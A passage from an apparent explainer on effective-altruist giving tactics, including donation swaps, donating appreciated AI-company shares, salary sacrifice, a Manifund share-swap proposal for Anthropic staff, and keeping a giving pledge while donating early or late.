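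Another reader suggested a donation swap to the commenter who regretted putting money into such a fund. Someone who had planned to support an ordinary charity would give, say, $10,000 to a lobbying group the commenter prefers. In return, the commenter would recommend a $10,000 grant from the fund to that person's charity. Both would get the result they wanted, and the money in the fund would still go to an eligible charity.

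Such swaps depend on trust, because whoever gives second could back out. They may also cause trouble under American law, which penalises donors who get more than an incidental benefit from a fund's grants and forbids people to reimburse each other's campaign contributions. A swap also achieves less than it seems to if the other person would have supported the lobbying group anyway.

People also swap donations with someone in another country, so that each can give to a charity that is tax-deductible where they live. An Australian on LessWrong offered to direct up to $3,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute this way, but expected to give only $2,000 without a swap. At a tax rate of one-third, a deductible gift of $3,000 would also have cost $2,000 after tax.

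### Giving shares or salary instead of cash

Donors whose shares have risen can avoid capital gains tax by giving the shares themselves. A Forum answer about personal finance called this the main tax tip for effective altruists. Suppose a donor bought AI shares for $1,200 that are now worth $12,000. If she sells them and pays 15% tax on the gain, $10,380 is left for charity. If she gives the shares instead, the charity can sell them and keep the full $12,000. She can usually also deduct the full value if she has owned them for more than a year.

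This matters most to people who bought AI shares early or received them from an employer. It doesn't help the engineer, whose investments are all in her retirement account. Donors can also deduct gifts of shares only up to 30% of their income in a year, compared with 60% for cash. They can carry the rest forward for five years, but someone with short timelines may not expect those later deductions to be worth much.

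Employees of charities can also donate by accepting lower pay. If someone on $80,000 asks her employer to keep $10,000 of it, neither of them pays payroll tax on that money, which saves each about $765. She also pays no income tax on it, even if she could not have deducted a donation. The drawback is that the money stays with her employer, which led Kaufman to go back to full pay. Not every employer allows this arrangement, and his wife's no longer does.

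A proposal by Manifund (2025) would have helped Anthropic employees give before they could sell their shares. In its example, Alice works at Anthropic and wants to support MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. She puts $25,000 of shares into an account run by Manifund, and Anthropic's match raises this to $100,000. Dave, an outside donor, puts in $100,000 of cash and swaps it for Alice's shares. Alice can then give the cash to MATS at once, while Dave holds the shares. If they have grown fivefold by 2028, he can direct $500,000 to any charity he chooses.

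Alice might agree because she expects good opportunities to disappear, or because she might care about different things by 2028. Dave gets an investment he could not easily buy elsewhere, and will have more to give if Anthropic does well. In April 2025, Manifund noted that Anthropic was not very interested and was setting up a different arrangement.

The swap would have brought giving forward only if Dave would otherwise have kept his $100,000 invested. If he had planned to donate it that year anyway, charities would have received the same amounts at the same times, and he and Alice would only have exchanged the right to choose the recipients.

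The trade would also have been expensive for Alice. When Anthropic listed, it was worth about twenty-five times the $60 billion in the example. Each old share gained less because the company had issued new ones. If this reduced the growth by a fifth, Dave's $100,000 of shares would now be worth about $2 million. The trade would have been worth it for Alice only if a dollar given to MATS in 2025 did about twenty times as much good as a dollar she could give in 2027. She could not have known in advance how much the shares would rise, and Dave would have lost most of his money if Anthropic had failed.

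Anthropic's employees will need such swaps less once they can sell or donate their shares. The swaps could still help staff at AI companies that remain private.

### Keeping a pledge while giving early or late

The Giving What We Can pledge normally runs until retirement. It is not legally binding, so members who give early or late mostly have to decide for themselves whether they are keeping it.

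If the engineer gave $60,000 now, she would cover five years of her pledge at her present salary. If her pay then rose to $150,000, she would owe another $3,000 a year. If she lost her job instead, she would still have kept her pledge, but she could not reclaim the extra money she had given.

When a donor delays giving, it is harder to tell whether she is keeping her pledge. A commenter on Kaufman's post suggested that effective altruists could aim to "give+save 50% every year", counting donations and savings together. That would suit a donor who is unsure when to give, but she could meet the target for years by saving alone and then spend the savings on herself.

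She can avoid this by putting the promised money into a donor-advised fund each year. If her $12,000 grew tenfold there, all $120,000 would have to go to charity. If it grew in her own account, she would have to decide whether she had promised the original $12,000 or everything it grew into. She might find it easier to decide that before the money grows, and to write down a deadline for giving it away at the same time.
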